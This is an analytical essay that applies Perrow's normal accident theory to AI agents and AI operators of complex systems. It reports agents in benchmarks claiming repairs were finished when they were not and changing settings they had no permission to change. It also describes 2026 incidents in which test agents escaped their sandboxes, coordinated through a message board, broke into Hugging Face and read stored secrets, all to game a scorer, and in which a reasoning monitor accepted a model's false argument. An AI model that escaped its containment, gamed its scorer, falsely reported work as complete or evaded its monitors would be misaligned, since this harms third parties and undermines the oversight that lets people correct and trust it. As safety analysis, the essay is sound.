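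Voting can still be useful. Using five models instead of one roughly halved the error rate, even in the example with a common cause. In Chen's experiments, a group of different models of similar quality beat repeated answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. But when Chen combined models of unequal quality, the majority was usually less accurate than the best member, because weaker models outvoted it.

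### Checks that bring in new information

These results support Perrow's view that backups protect a system only if they fail independently. They also show that independence is hard to obtain, since models from different makers may have learned the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli (2026), who found that nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

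A better backup uses evidence that the first model did not have. Li and colleagues give the example of a paper that cites an invented article. The citation may look perfect, and ten models that read only the paper would have no more basis for rejecting it than one would. Searching a library catalog shows whether the article exists. For computer code, running the program can serve the same purpose.

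Li and colleagues also calculate how often such checks are needed. If each step of a task is correct 95 percent of the time, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is 0.95ⁿ, which is just above one half after 13 steps and 0.6 percent after 100. Suppose an outside check after every 13 steps corrects 99 percent of the faulty work it receives and never spoils good work. Then the chance that an error gets past any of the eight checks in a 100-step task is at most 3.8 percent. The figures are illustrative, but they show why an agent needs checks during a long task, especially before any irreversible step.

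### Real stakes, long operation and human repair

Most of these experiments used short tasks with known answers, such as mathematics problems, so researchers could score the results immediately and wrong answers harmed nobody. Agents working in a company may pay invoices or change live systems, and their mistakes may go unnoticed until a customer complains. Experiments also usually confine agents to the exercise, but the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation reached another company's systems.

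Errors may become harder to remove as agents build on them. When Xie and colleagues corrected the planted error at the second step, the agents had produced one round of work based on it. By the sixth step, they had produced an average of 3.9 rounds. Over months, a group could accumulate far more faulty work, but it would also encounter more evidence against the error. The experiments were too short to show which effect is stronger, and the fitted model assumes that agents accept and drop errors at constant rates.

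People could improve or worsen the results. An employee who recognized the outdated notice could end the cascade with one message. But Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. People sometimes missed the AI's errors and sometimes changed its correct answers to wrong ones. A fair test of human repair has to count the errors people miss or introduce as well as the ones they fix.

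*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends moving from simulations to real use in stages, so that early failures do little harm. A company whose agents handle refunds could first test them on old cases, then have staff approve each refund, and later let the agents issue small refunds without approval. If the company added a few known errors during the second stage, it could measure how many the staff caught and how long it took to catch them.

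## Trials of AI as the operator of complex systems

Staff who supervise AI agents can fail to keep up with them, as the operators at Three Mile Island failed to keep up with the reactor. Perrow's theory depends on this limit to how quickly people can understand a system, because a normal accident is one that operators cannot understand in time. An AI operator is an AI system that monitors another system and acts to keep it running. It might raise the limit, since it can read every log and act within seconds.

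At Three Mile Island, an AI operator could have sorted through more than 100 alarms and noticed at once that the emergency valves were closed. But no instrument measured the water in the core, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling pumps, as they had been trained to do. An AI operator that had learned from the same manuals might have made the same mistake sooner.

### The case for AI first responders

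Software companies keep engineers on call to deal with failures at any hour. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues that AI agents should take over as first responders. Companies set their alarms to go off rarely because they want to avoid waking engineers. An agent could respond to far more alarms, so a company could run thousands of checks instead of fifty and investigate small changes before they became outages. The agent would fix what it could and call an engineer only for new problems, after gathering the evidence.

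Tane is building a company on this idea, but he recommends a cautious first step. For two weeks, an agent with read-only access analyzes a team's noisiest alert before any engineer does. The team then counts how often its engineers reached a conclusion that the agent had not.

Ashby's law, from the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, gives this proposal some theoretical support. Under this law, a controller's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it has to correct. If 100 disturbances each require a different response, an operator with 20 responses can correct at most 20 of them. Fixed automation has only the responses its programmers gave it, whereas an AI agent can put together new ones. But the law gives only a necessary condition for control, and an agent with enough responses may still choose the wrong one.

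### Repairing software

In 2026, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues), *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues) and *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues) gave agents faulty software services to repair.

| Test | Task | Models | Best result by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, May | 90 failure scenarios, one at a time | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, all since superseded | 61% correctly diagnosed and repaired |
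| Tian and colleagues, September | About 60 overlapping faults in an hour | Two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.3% repaired in time |
| Fu and colleagues, October | 20 repairs, with an hour for each | Ten, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% repaired safely |

The agents in the October test were fast, taking a median of 3.3 minutes to reach their first correct action. In 55 percent of attempts they carried out every step of the reference solution, but 41 percent of those attempts failed. In about half of these failures, the agent said it was finished when the service had not yet recovered. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, often because it went on to change something else. Having the models reason longer raised the success rate only from 39 to 44 percent and more than doubled the cost.

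When a service had several faults, agents often carried out only part of the repair. Fu and colleagues counted 595 such attempts. The agents declared 549 of them complete, but only 15 succeeded. This is a serious weakness in an operator that is supposed to call for help when it cannot solve a problem.

One kind of failure in the May test closely resembles a normal accident. A program waits only 50 milliseconds for a reply and then retries up to 30 times. When a brief shortage of computing power delays the replies, the retries add enough work to keep the system overloaded after the shortage ends. No agent identified both interacting causes in any failure of this type. On 13 problems of unfamiliar kinds, the three strongest agents succeeded 15 to 28 percent of the time, compared with 58 to 64 percent on problems from older tests. These rates are rough, because one agent scored 49 percent on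 the same 13 problems after the researchers added unrelated disturbances that should have made them harder.

Agents also repaired 22 to 62 percent of the failures they had misdiagnosed, for instance by trying a standard remedy or continuing to experiment. Perrow assumed that operators must understand a failure before they can safely act. That assumption is weaker for software than for a reactor, because a wrong guess in software may require only a restart.

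The September result was very poor, but the test was deliberately harsh. On average about six faults were active at once, and each lasted only four to twelve minutes before the researchers removed it, so human engineers might have done badly too. A set of fixed rules with no AI repaired 2.4 percent of the faults, slightly more than the best agent. As faults accumulated, one agent went from filing about 4 reports per check to about 36, while inspecting the system only a little more. Some agents left users with worse service than if nobody had acted.

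For a human comparison, Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test of database repairs published in July. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of the cases, compared with 17.9 percent for the best automated system.

### Power supplies and chemical plants

*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested agents on power cuts in a simulated home, which is far simpler than a regional grid. The agents had to store energy beforehand, ration it during the cut and restore the devices afterwards. The two best models fixed 94 and 96 percent of the faults.

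One weaker model could not reconnect a smart plug. It sent a message that marked the plug as online, then treated that status as proof that the repair had worked. A false reading also misled the operators at Three Mile Island, but it came from the design of the relief-valve light rather than from the operators themselves.

In November 2026, Vyas and Mercangöz reported tests on a simulated chemical plant with 20 fault scenarios in *OperAItor*. Without an AI agent, the plant shut down in 18 of them. With each of three small language models, whose proposed actions were checked before taking effect, it shut down in 5 to 8. With a fourth, weaker model, the plant shut down 13 times with no check, 7 times when fixed rules screened the actions, and 15 times when a language model judged them.

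These results are encouraging for keeping a plant running but provide less evidence about preventing disasters. The agents could not override the plant's 11 automatic safety functions, and a shutdown usually meant that those functions had worked. One of the checks predicted each action's effects with the same equations that simulated the plant, so its predictions were more accurate than they would be for a real plant. In four scenarios where the plant lost cooling, no single action available to the agent would have helped, which means that it had too few responses in Ashby's terms.

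Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) write in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that real plants still rely on people when a fault falls outside the programmed logic. They propose that AI suggest actions and a separate program approve them. *NuHF Claw* (2026) similarly limits AI to advising the human crew in nuclear control rooms.

### AI operators at Google and Anthropic

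Google has the most extensive field record. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an agent called AI Operator that has run on thousands of incidents there. The agent repairs minor problems on its own but needs an engineer's approval for critical ones. The paper gives no success rate.

In a controlled comparison, a simpler tool that suggests a likely cause to the engineer on call reduced the average time to bring an incident under control by 10 percent. This is good evidence that AI advice helps engineers, but it doesn't show how well an AI operator performs without them.

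Anthropic's *Claude on call*, which promotes one of the company's products, describes Claude as the first responder for failures in Anthropic's system for building and testing software. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. An engineer usually reviews any fix Claude proposes.

Alex Palcuie, another Anthropic engineer, is less enthusiastic. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 conference talk, he says that Claude cannot yet replace the engineers who keep it running. It is, however, much better than people at searching logs. One New Year's Eve, Claude traced a rise in server errors to about 200 accounts, each sending exactly 22 images. It then found that they belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 suspicious new accounts and concluded that the real problem was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported a software bug.

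But Claude repeatedly confuses cause and effect. To save work, Anthropic's servers store intermediate results from each conversation. When the servers lose these results, they have to redo the work, and the graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. Each time, Claude concludes that demand has risen and the company needs more servers. Palcuie has corrected Claude six or seven times, and thinks a new colleague would believe its explanation.

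### Local and central control

Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems need both local discretion and central control. An AI operator removes part of this dilemma because one system can follow both the details of each machine and the state of the whole. Google's AI Operator can start other agents to investigate parts of a problem, while a central program called Actus checks every proposed repair for conflicts and signs of unusual risk. If the risk seems high, Actus refers the decision to an engineer. Engineers can also pause all the agents' actions with a "Red Button".

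This arrangement addresses the lack of information better than the question of authority. Actus offers agents only a limited set of repairs. At Three Mile Island the operators needed to break a rule, and a central program that enforced the rule would have blocked the correct action. Agents with more freedom may instead break rules they should follow. In Fu and colleagues' test, agents changed a setting they had no permission to change in 448 of the 1,948 failed attempts. Somebody still has to decide in advance when an agent may depart from procedure, and this is hardest for unforeseen failures.

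### When an automatic repair fails

Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, replied to Tane a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He agrees that agents will fix many incidents, and says they will need permission to act without asking. He predicts that one day they will meet a problem too complex for them and, instead of calling an engineer, will attempt repairs that make it worse. Engineers will then have to work out the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs and what the agents are doing, possibly while the agents are still making changes.

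Hochstein also concludes from Ashby's law that a controller complex enough to handle many situations is hard for people to understand. More capable models may be even harder to predict, because they can pursue a goal in ways no colleague would consider.

Tane and Hochstein could both be right, as a simple formula shows:

average length of an incident = p·a + (1 − p)·k·h

Here p is the share of incidents the agent fixes, a is the time it takes, h is the time engineers would need working from the start, and k is the length of an incident that engineers take over after a failed repair, as a multiple of h. Suppose the agent fixes 64 percent of incidents in 10 minutes each, and engineers would need an hour. The average incident is then shorter with the agent as long as k is below about 2.5. But long outages often do disproportionate harm. If harm grows with the square of outage length, the agent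 does more harm than good once k exceeds about 1.7. The agent also tends to fail on the hardest incidents, which would have taken engineers more than an hour, so its real advantage is probably smaller.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why k might be large. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, so the human operator gets the hardest problems. But the operator no longer gets regular practice, so their skills fade. The operator must also watch a machine that rarely fails, which people do badly. And if a company installed the machine because it makes better or faster decisions than people, a person cannot reliably check those decisions as they happen.

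Palcuie has the same worry about AI. Junior engineers learn from easy incidents, so if Claude handles those, the engineers may be unprepared for a big one. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially, and want engineers to design safety limits instead. But when AI Operator cannot find a cause, it passes the incident to an engineer, who needs those manual skills.

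In *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (2026), John Allspaw describes how an organization might miss the problem. Experienced engineers learn where the AI goes wrong and quietly check its answers. Managers see only faster repairs and allow no time for checking. Newer engineers, who never learned the system without AI, accept the AI's answers. When a wrong diagnosis makes an outage worse, the company blames the engineer who failed to verify it. Allspaw made up these examples to illustrate a pattern that David Woods and Sidney Dekker had found with earlier technology, so the examples don't show how often the pattern occurs with AI. But Palcuie's account of the lost store suggests that the first steps are realistic.

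Woods, who studies how people work with automation, uses the phrase "strong and wrong" for a machine that acts powerfully on a mistaken picture of the world. Woods's December 2025 slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, summarize Rayo and colleagues' review of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some of them, one automated system had compensated for another's fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. This directly supports Hochstein's mechanism, but the review covered only flights on which something had gone wrong, so it cannot show how often automation prevented an accident.

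### Whether understanding keeps up with complexity

AI operators probably add more understanding than confusion when a software fault is familiar. They find relevant evidence faster than engineers do, and a wrong suggestion usually does little damage if an engineer reviews it. In tests so far, they seem to add more confusion than understanding when several faults interact, because they tend to settle on one cause and stop looking.

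The systems are also becoming more complicated, partly because of AI. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that some organizations hope to produce code up to four times as fast. With so many changes, undoing a faulty release becomes riskier, because it may also remove unrelated repairs made since. Palcuie fears that companies will use cheaper programming to build ever more complicated software, but also thinks that agents might be able to simplify it. A company could find out which is happening by recording what share of incidents its engineers still cannot explain a week later. If that share fell while the software grew, it would suggest that engineers were coming to understand their systems better.

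### Failing from the same cause

An AI operator is of little use as a backup if it fails along with the system it watches. Palcuie's job includes fixing Claude without Claude's help. The AWS outage of October 2025 interrupted ChatGPT, so an AWS customer who relied on ChatGPT to diagnose failures could have lost both at once. A fairly simple remedy is to use a model that can run without an internet connection. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez included such models, and one of their best needs only about 14 gigabytes of memory.

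False data is harder to guard against. A broken sensor can mislead both a machine and its AI operator, as one misled both the software and the pilots of the 737 MAX. The operator may also rely on the same mistaken assumption as the model that wrote the software, and so overlook the fault. Google keeps the agent that writes code separate from the agent that tests it, but this helps only partly, since separate models often make the same mistakes.

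### A trial that could settle the question

The most useful trial would measure k. Researchers could run identical copies of a software service and introduce the same faults into each. Engineers would respond from the start in one group of copies. In the other, an AI operator would respond first, and engineers would take over when it requested help or when they noticed it failing. Some faults should be harmless alone but damaging in combination. Others should give false readings or cut off the cloud service that the AI operator depends on. For several months before the trial, the engineers in the second group should leave routine incidents to AI, so that the results include the effect of any loss of skill.

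Tane's case would be much stronger if the second group had less total harm and less harm in its worst incidents. Hochstein's warning would be correct if that group recovered faster on average but its worst incidents lasted longer and did more damage.

Large companies could also learn from ordinary operation by randomly choosing which incidents go to an AI operator first. If one incident in 1,000 went the way Hochstein fears, a company would need about 3,000 incidents for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such case. Google may already have enough incidents, but it would have to publish data on its longest ones as well as its averages.

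Nobody could run a trial of an AI operator on a working nuclear or chemical plant, so researchers would have to use simulators. A simulator includes only the interactions that its designers knew how to model. It could test whether the AI recognizes a stuck valve while a hundred alarms are sounding, but it would be a poor test of how the AI handles interactions nobody had thought of.

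## Reports on the 2026 break-outs of AI agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins by their own models during tests. People have since explained the OpenAI case as a normal accident, a lapse in basic security, or the result of misaligned models or bad management.

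### How the OpenAI incident developed

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test how well a model can break into software. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards found in its customers' versions to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they shared a server that supplied software packages, and that server could reach the internet.

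OpenAI's technical report of August 26 traces the misuse of this server to training runs in May. An agent that could not find a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Agents in other sandboxes found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. At that stage, the agents needed only the ordinary access OpenAI had given them.

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
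|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reached the internet | Around this time, an internal team noticed |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity crashed the package server | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, replaced the server and fixed the flaw they had found |
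| July 7 | Tests resumed | |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its data was affected |
| July 19–20 | An alert flagged activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and found that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |

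The agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that they read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert. The immediate harm was limited, but Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

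The most detailed account of the agents' behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model. One agent became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from it, directly or through others.

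The attack gained the agents nothing. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, a check that OpenAI had never included. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

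### How much time there was

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and looks for signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this software covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

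This allows an estimate of the coupling ratio, which is response time divided by time to harm. The agents reached the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face on July 11, so the time to harm was about three days. OpenAI stopped the tests 11 or 12 days after July 8, which gives a ratio of about 4. If the monitor had been running, an alert would have come within two days. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts unless they can show the alert is false. With an alert within two days and a pause within 30 minutes of it, the ratio would have been below 0.7.

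The system was tightly coupled only because nobody was watching the right records. Staff could also have stopped the tests at any time without endangering anyone.

### The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. In August, Anthropic found a fourth while preparing records for METR, which had agreed to investigate. In each case, Anthropic had told its model Claude to break into a fictional target and said that there was no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open without either company knowing.

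| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Reasoned that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
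| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

These incidents were mostly component failure accidents. Anyone who knew that a hacking test had an open internet connection could have predicted that an agent might attack a real system. The Opus 4.7 case involved more bad luck, because the incorrect instructions and the shared company name contributed along with the open connection. But isolating the tests was a basic requirement, and Anthropic believes that doing so as intended would have prevented all four incidents.

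In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. It revised that view in September, after staff had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier work were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless.

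Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which checks a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that everything was simulated. This is a common-mode failure, since the model and its monitor both failed by accepting the same false argument. A monitor that looked only at network connections would at least have had separate evidence. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught these behaviors.

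Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that Meta also disclosed a real-world hack during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The problem was therefore not confined to one company's models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

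### The case for a normal accident

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988. A graduate student wrote the worm to measure the size of the early internet, but a bug made it overload about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The shock led to the first computer emergency response team. The foundation argues that such accidents are inevitable in complex systems, and that society should welcome the ones that do little damage and reveal a weakness.

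That is a good reason to study the incident, but it does not show that the incident was a normal accident. The foundation does not examine how the parts interacted or how much time people had to respond. Its precedent is also doubtful, because a single program with a design error, copied onto thousands of machines, looks more like a component failure. Perrow's own test is stricter. It requires an interaction that nobody foresaw or could understand at the time and, in the purest cases, that nobody made serious mistakes or was under pressure to hurry.

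The interaction in May was probably unforeseen. A package server, a shared password, thousands of parallel agents and some impossible tasks were each fairly harmless, but together they produced a group of agents that nobody had designed. By July 7, the danger was much harder to call unforeseen, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents use a message board, reach the internet and take over a server. Agents in training had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, though OpenAI found no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July attack.

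OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models, as reported in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. That underestimate explains why OpenAI designed the tests as it did, but it explains less well why OpenAI restarted them two days after discovering that agents had taken control of a server.

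The agents' activity was hard to understand in detail. They used their own abbreviations, worked on many projects at once and sometimes interfered with each other. Even METR's investigators, with six days at OpenAI and extensive AI help, could not read most of the records themselves. But staff did not need to understand all of this to stop the tests. On June 27, responders connected the strange network traffic with an improvised message board. Eight days later, the leaders deciding whether to restart after the server crash did not know about the board or did not grasp its importance.

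Before Three Mile Island, a warning stalled, which Perrow could excuse because it was one of thousands of reports and the correct rule was not obvious. OpenAI has a weaker excuse, because its warnings came from the same kind of test on the same server within a few weeks, and an extended pause would have been an obvious response.

### Precautions, management and ignored warnings

Several of the weaknesses were basic. Many sandboxes used the same credentials, and agents instructed to find security flaws could reach a server connected to the internet. OpenAI has since separated its systems more strictly and restricted their internet access. But the agents also exploited some previously unknown flaws, so better passwords alone would not have been enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports researchers' warnings that better security controls alone will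 not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

A New York Times investigation, republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), found that two employees had warned top executives months earlier. The executives told them that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. If this is accurate, it is strong evidence that the attack was not a normal accident in the strict sense, because Perrow excluded disasters that better management would have prevented.

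A warning about the specific fault that later caused harm, with a practical remedy, is better evidence of bad management than a general complaint about security. The decisions of June 27 and July 7 are stronger evidence than the employees' emails, because OpenAI has described those decisions and they concerned the tests that led to the breach.

OpenAI's judgment of these decisions is inconsistent. On August 26, it wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post the same day it admitted a mistake, writing that they "should have".

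David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that the company's method of releasing systems and correcting problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). This resembles Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable, but Robinson was describing a company policy, which OpenAI can change without giving up AI agents.

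In OpenAI's defense, the tests were themselves a safety measure, meant to reveal what the models could do before release. Staff investigated the July crash within a day, fixed the flaw they had found and told the server software's developer about it. Perrow warned that safety measures can create new hazards, as these tests did. But that risk makes it more important to watch the tests closely, and OpenAI had the means to do so.

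### Misaligned models

OpenAI lists four kinds of misaligned behavior that contributed to the attack: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 percent. Yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

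(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that OpenAI's models had solved at least once.

Training had encouraged some of this behavior. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them.

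The agents also weakened each other's restraint. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A test of the first agent alone might have recorded the pause as good behavior. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

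OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But none of these was rare in the tests. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, the models seldom gave up, and agents had been making message boards since May. In July, they set up two separate boards within about five hours.

Scharre's point that rare errors become likely over enough trials also applies here. If each of *n* agents independently has a chance *p* of starting a message board, the chance that at least one does so is

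1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and there are 20,000 agents, the chance of at least one board is about 86 percent, and a single board may be enough to draw in hundreds of other agents. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests. A similar reduction in *p* would lower the chance to about 2 percent for one batch of tests, but over 50 such batches it would rise to about 63 percent.

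Misaligned models are therefore a necessary part of the explanation, but only a part. The attack on Hugging Face required both a misaligned agent and a sandbox that was not properly isolated.

### Whether agents are components

An AI agent could fit Perrow's theory as a kind of operator, since it receives a task, interprets incomplete information and sometimes makes mistakes. But the operators at Three Mile Island wanted to keep the plant safe, whereas OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test that did not score the safety of the surrounding systems.

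Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do. Because the harm was a by-product of another goal, the agents were neither ordinary components nor attackers in the usual sense.

The difference matters most for the probability of an accident. In Perrow's accidents, small failures happen to coincide, which is why several layers of protection usually work. Suppose three barriers each have 100 possible weak points, and one point in each is faulty. A random disturbance that strikes one point in each barrier has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. An agent that tests one point at a time and remembers the results needs at most 300 attempts. If it shares what it finds, other agents may need only three.

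Safety estimates based on random failures are therefore far too optimistic for an agent that is looking for a way past the controls. OpenAI now sensibly recommends overlapping, independent controls, but independence protects less against a persistent agent than against random faults such as a stuck valve. Security engineers already plan for intelligent opponents, so their methods are better suited to this part of the problem.

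Perrow's theory still helps explain how the group formed. No agent set out to create a collective of 1,200. One left a note, others found it, and they began using a server meant for distributing software to organize their work. This was an unplanned interaction through a shared component, and anyone trying to anticipate it would have had to look beyond any single agent. The theory fits the agents' first contact in May much better than their attack in July, when they deliberately combined weaknesses they had found.

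The Anthropic cases fit less well. Each run involved one agent working alone. Perrow's ideas help explain how the instructions and the internet connection came to contradict each other, but not why a model continued after recognizing that it was attacking a real company.

### What company reports can establish

The basic sequence of events at OpenAI is well supported because Hugging Face investigated separately. OpenAI found stolen credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's records also contained the address of OpenAI's package server, a connection that OpenAI could not easily have invented or hidden.

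Causes are more open to interpretation, and each company has a stake in the interpretation. A company looks less blameworthy if the cause was a "rare confluence" rather than a decision to continue after a warning, or a misunderstanding with a partner rather than a reckless model. Anthropic's revision in September is reassuring in one respect, because the new explanation was less flattering to its models. But it also shows that a company's first explanation can be unreliable even when the company publishes it in good faith.

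METR's investigation provides an outside check, but only on the agents' behavior. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where its report notes otherwise. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so it could not settle the argument about management. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did much of the analysis, and METR found that it made errors and tended to accept the agents' point of view. METR also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its editing decisions.

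Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. Collins (2026) reports in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that the company delayed disclosing another incident.

The known incidents are also a poor guide to how common such events are. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs and found six harmful ones, about one in 23,500, but missed the fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. It later searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. These figures cover Anthropic's tests and training, not agents working for customers, which have more safeguards and different tasks. Victims cannot be relied on to report missed incidents either, because the two companies Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed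 the intrusions.

OpenAI could do most to settle the dispute by publishing what the people who approved the July 7 restart knew. If they had never heard about the message board and the earlier internet access, the attack would be more like Three Mile Island. If they knew and went ahead to meet a release date, Perrow would have classed it with *Challenger*.

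## Whether the evidence argues for slowing or abandoning some uses

Perrow did not want to shut down every system prone to normal accidents. In the last chapter of his book, he judged technologies by their net catastrophic potential, which combined the harm that system accidents and component failure accidents could do, and by the cost of getting the same benefits another way.

### Perrow's three categories

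*Book Review* gives the categories and some of his examples:

| Category | Criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High catastrophic potential, cheap alternatives | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power |
| Restrict | Somewhat lower potential or costlier alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low potential, very costly alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highways |

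Perrow ignored deaths among operators, who are paid and know something of the danger. He counted more than 100 passenger deaths as a catastrophe. He was most concerned about bystanders and future generations, who have no say in the risk.

Perrow's first criterion includes component failures, so a technology could belong in his "abandon" category even if it never had a normal accident. Someone who blames OpenAI's managers for the attack on Hugging Face could therefore still want to restrict tests like the one involved. Normal accident theory adds a reason to doubt that better management would make the technology safe.

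Perrow admitted that his rankings were "impressionistic", and one of them soon looked wrong. He expected accidents at chemical plants to kill hundreds of bystanders at most, but the Bhopal disaster killed thousands within months of his book's publication.

### His case against expected values

The usual way to compare risks is to multiply the probability of an accident by the number of people it would kill:

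expected deaths per year = p × N

Perrow objected that nobody knows the probability of failure for a new technology. If a failure would kill 100 million people and its probability is one in 100 million a year, the expected toll is one death a year, which almost any benefit would justify. If the probability is one in 100,000 a year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year.

Experts can disagree widely about the risk of a catastrophe. *Book Review* cites the space shuttle, whose managers put that risk at about one in 100,000 flights while its engineers put it at about one in 100 or 200. The shuttle made 135 flights, and everyone aboard died on two of them.

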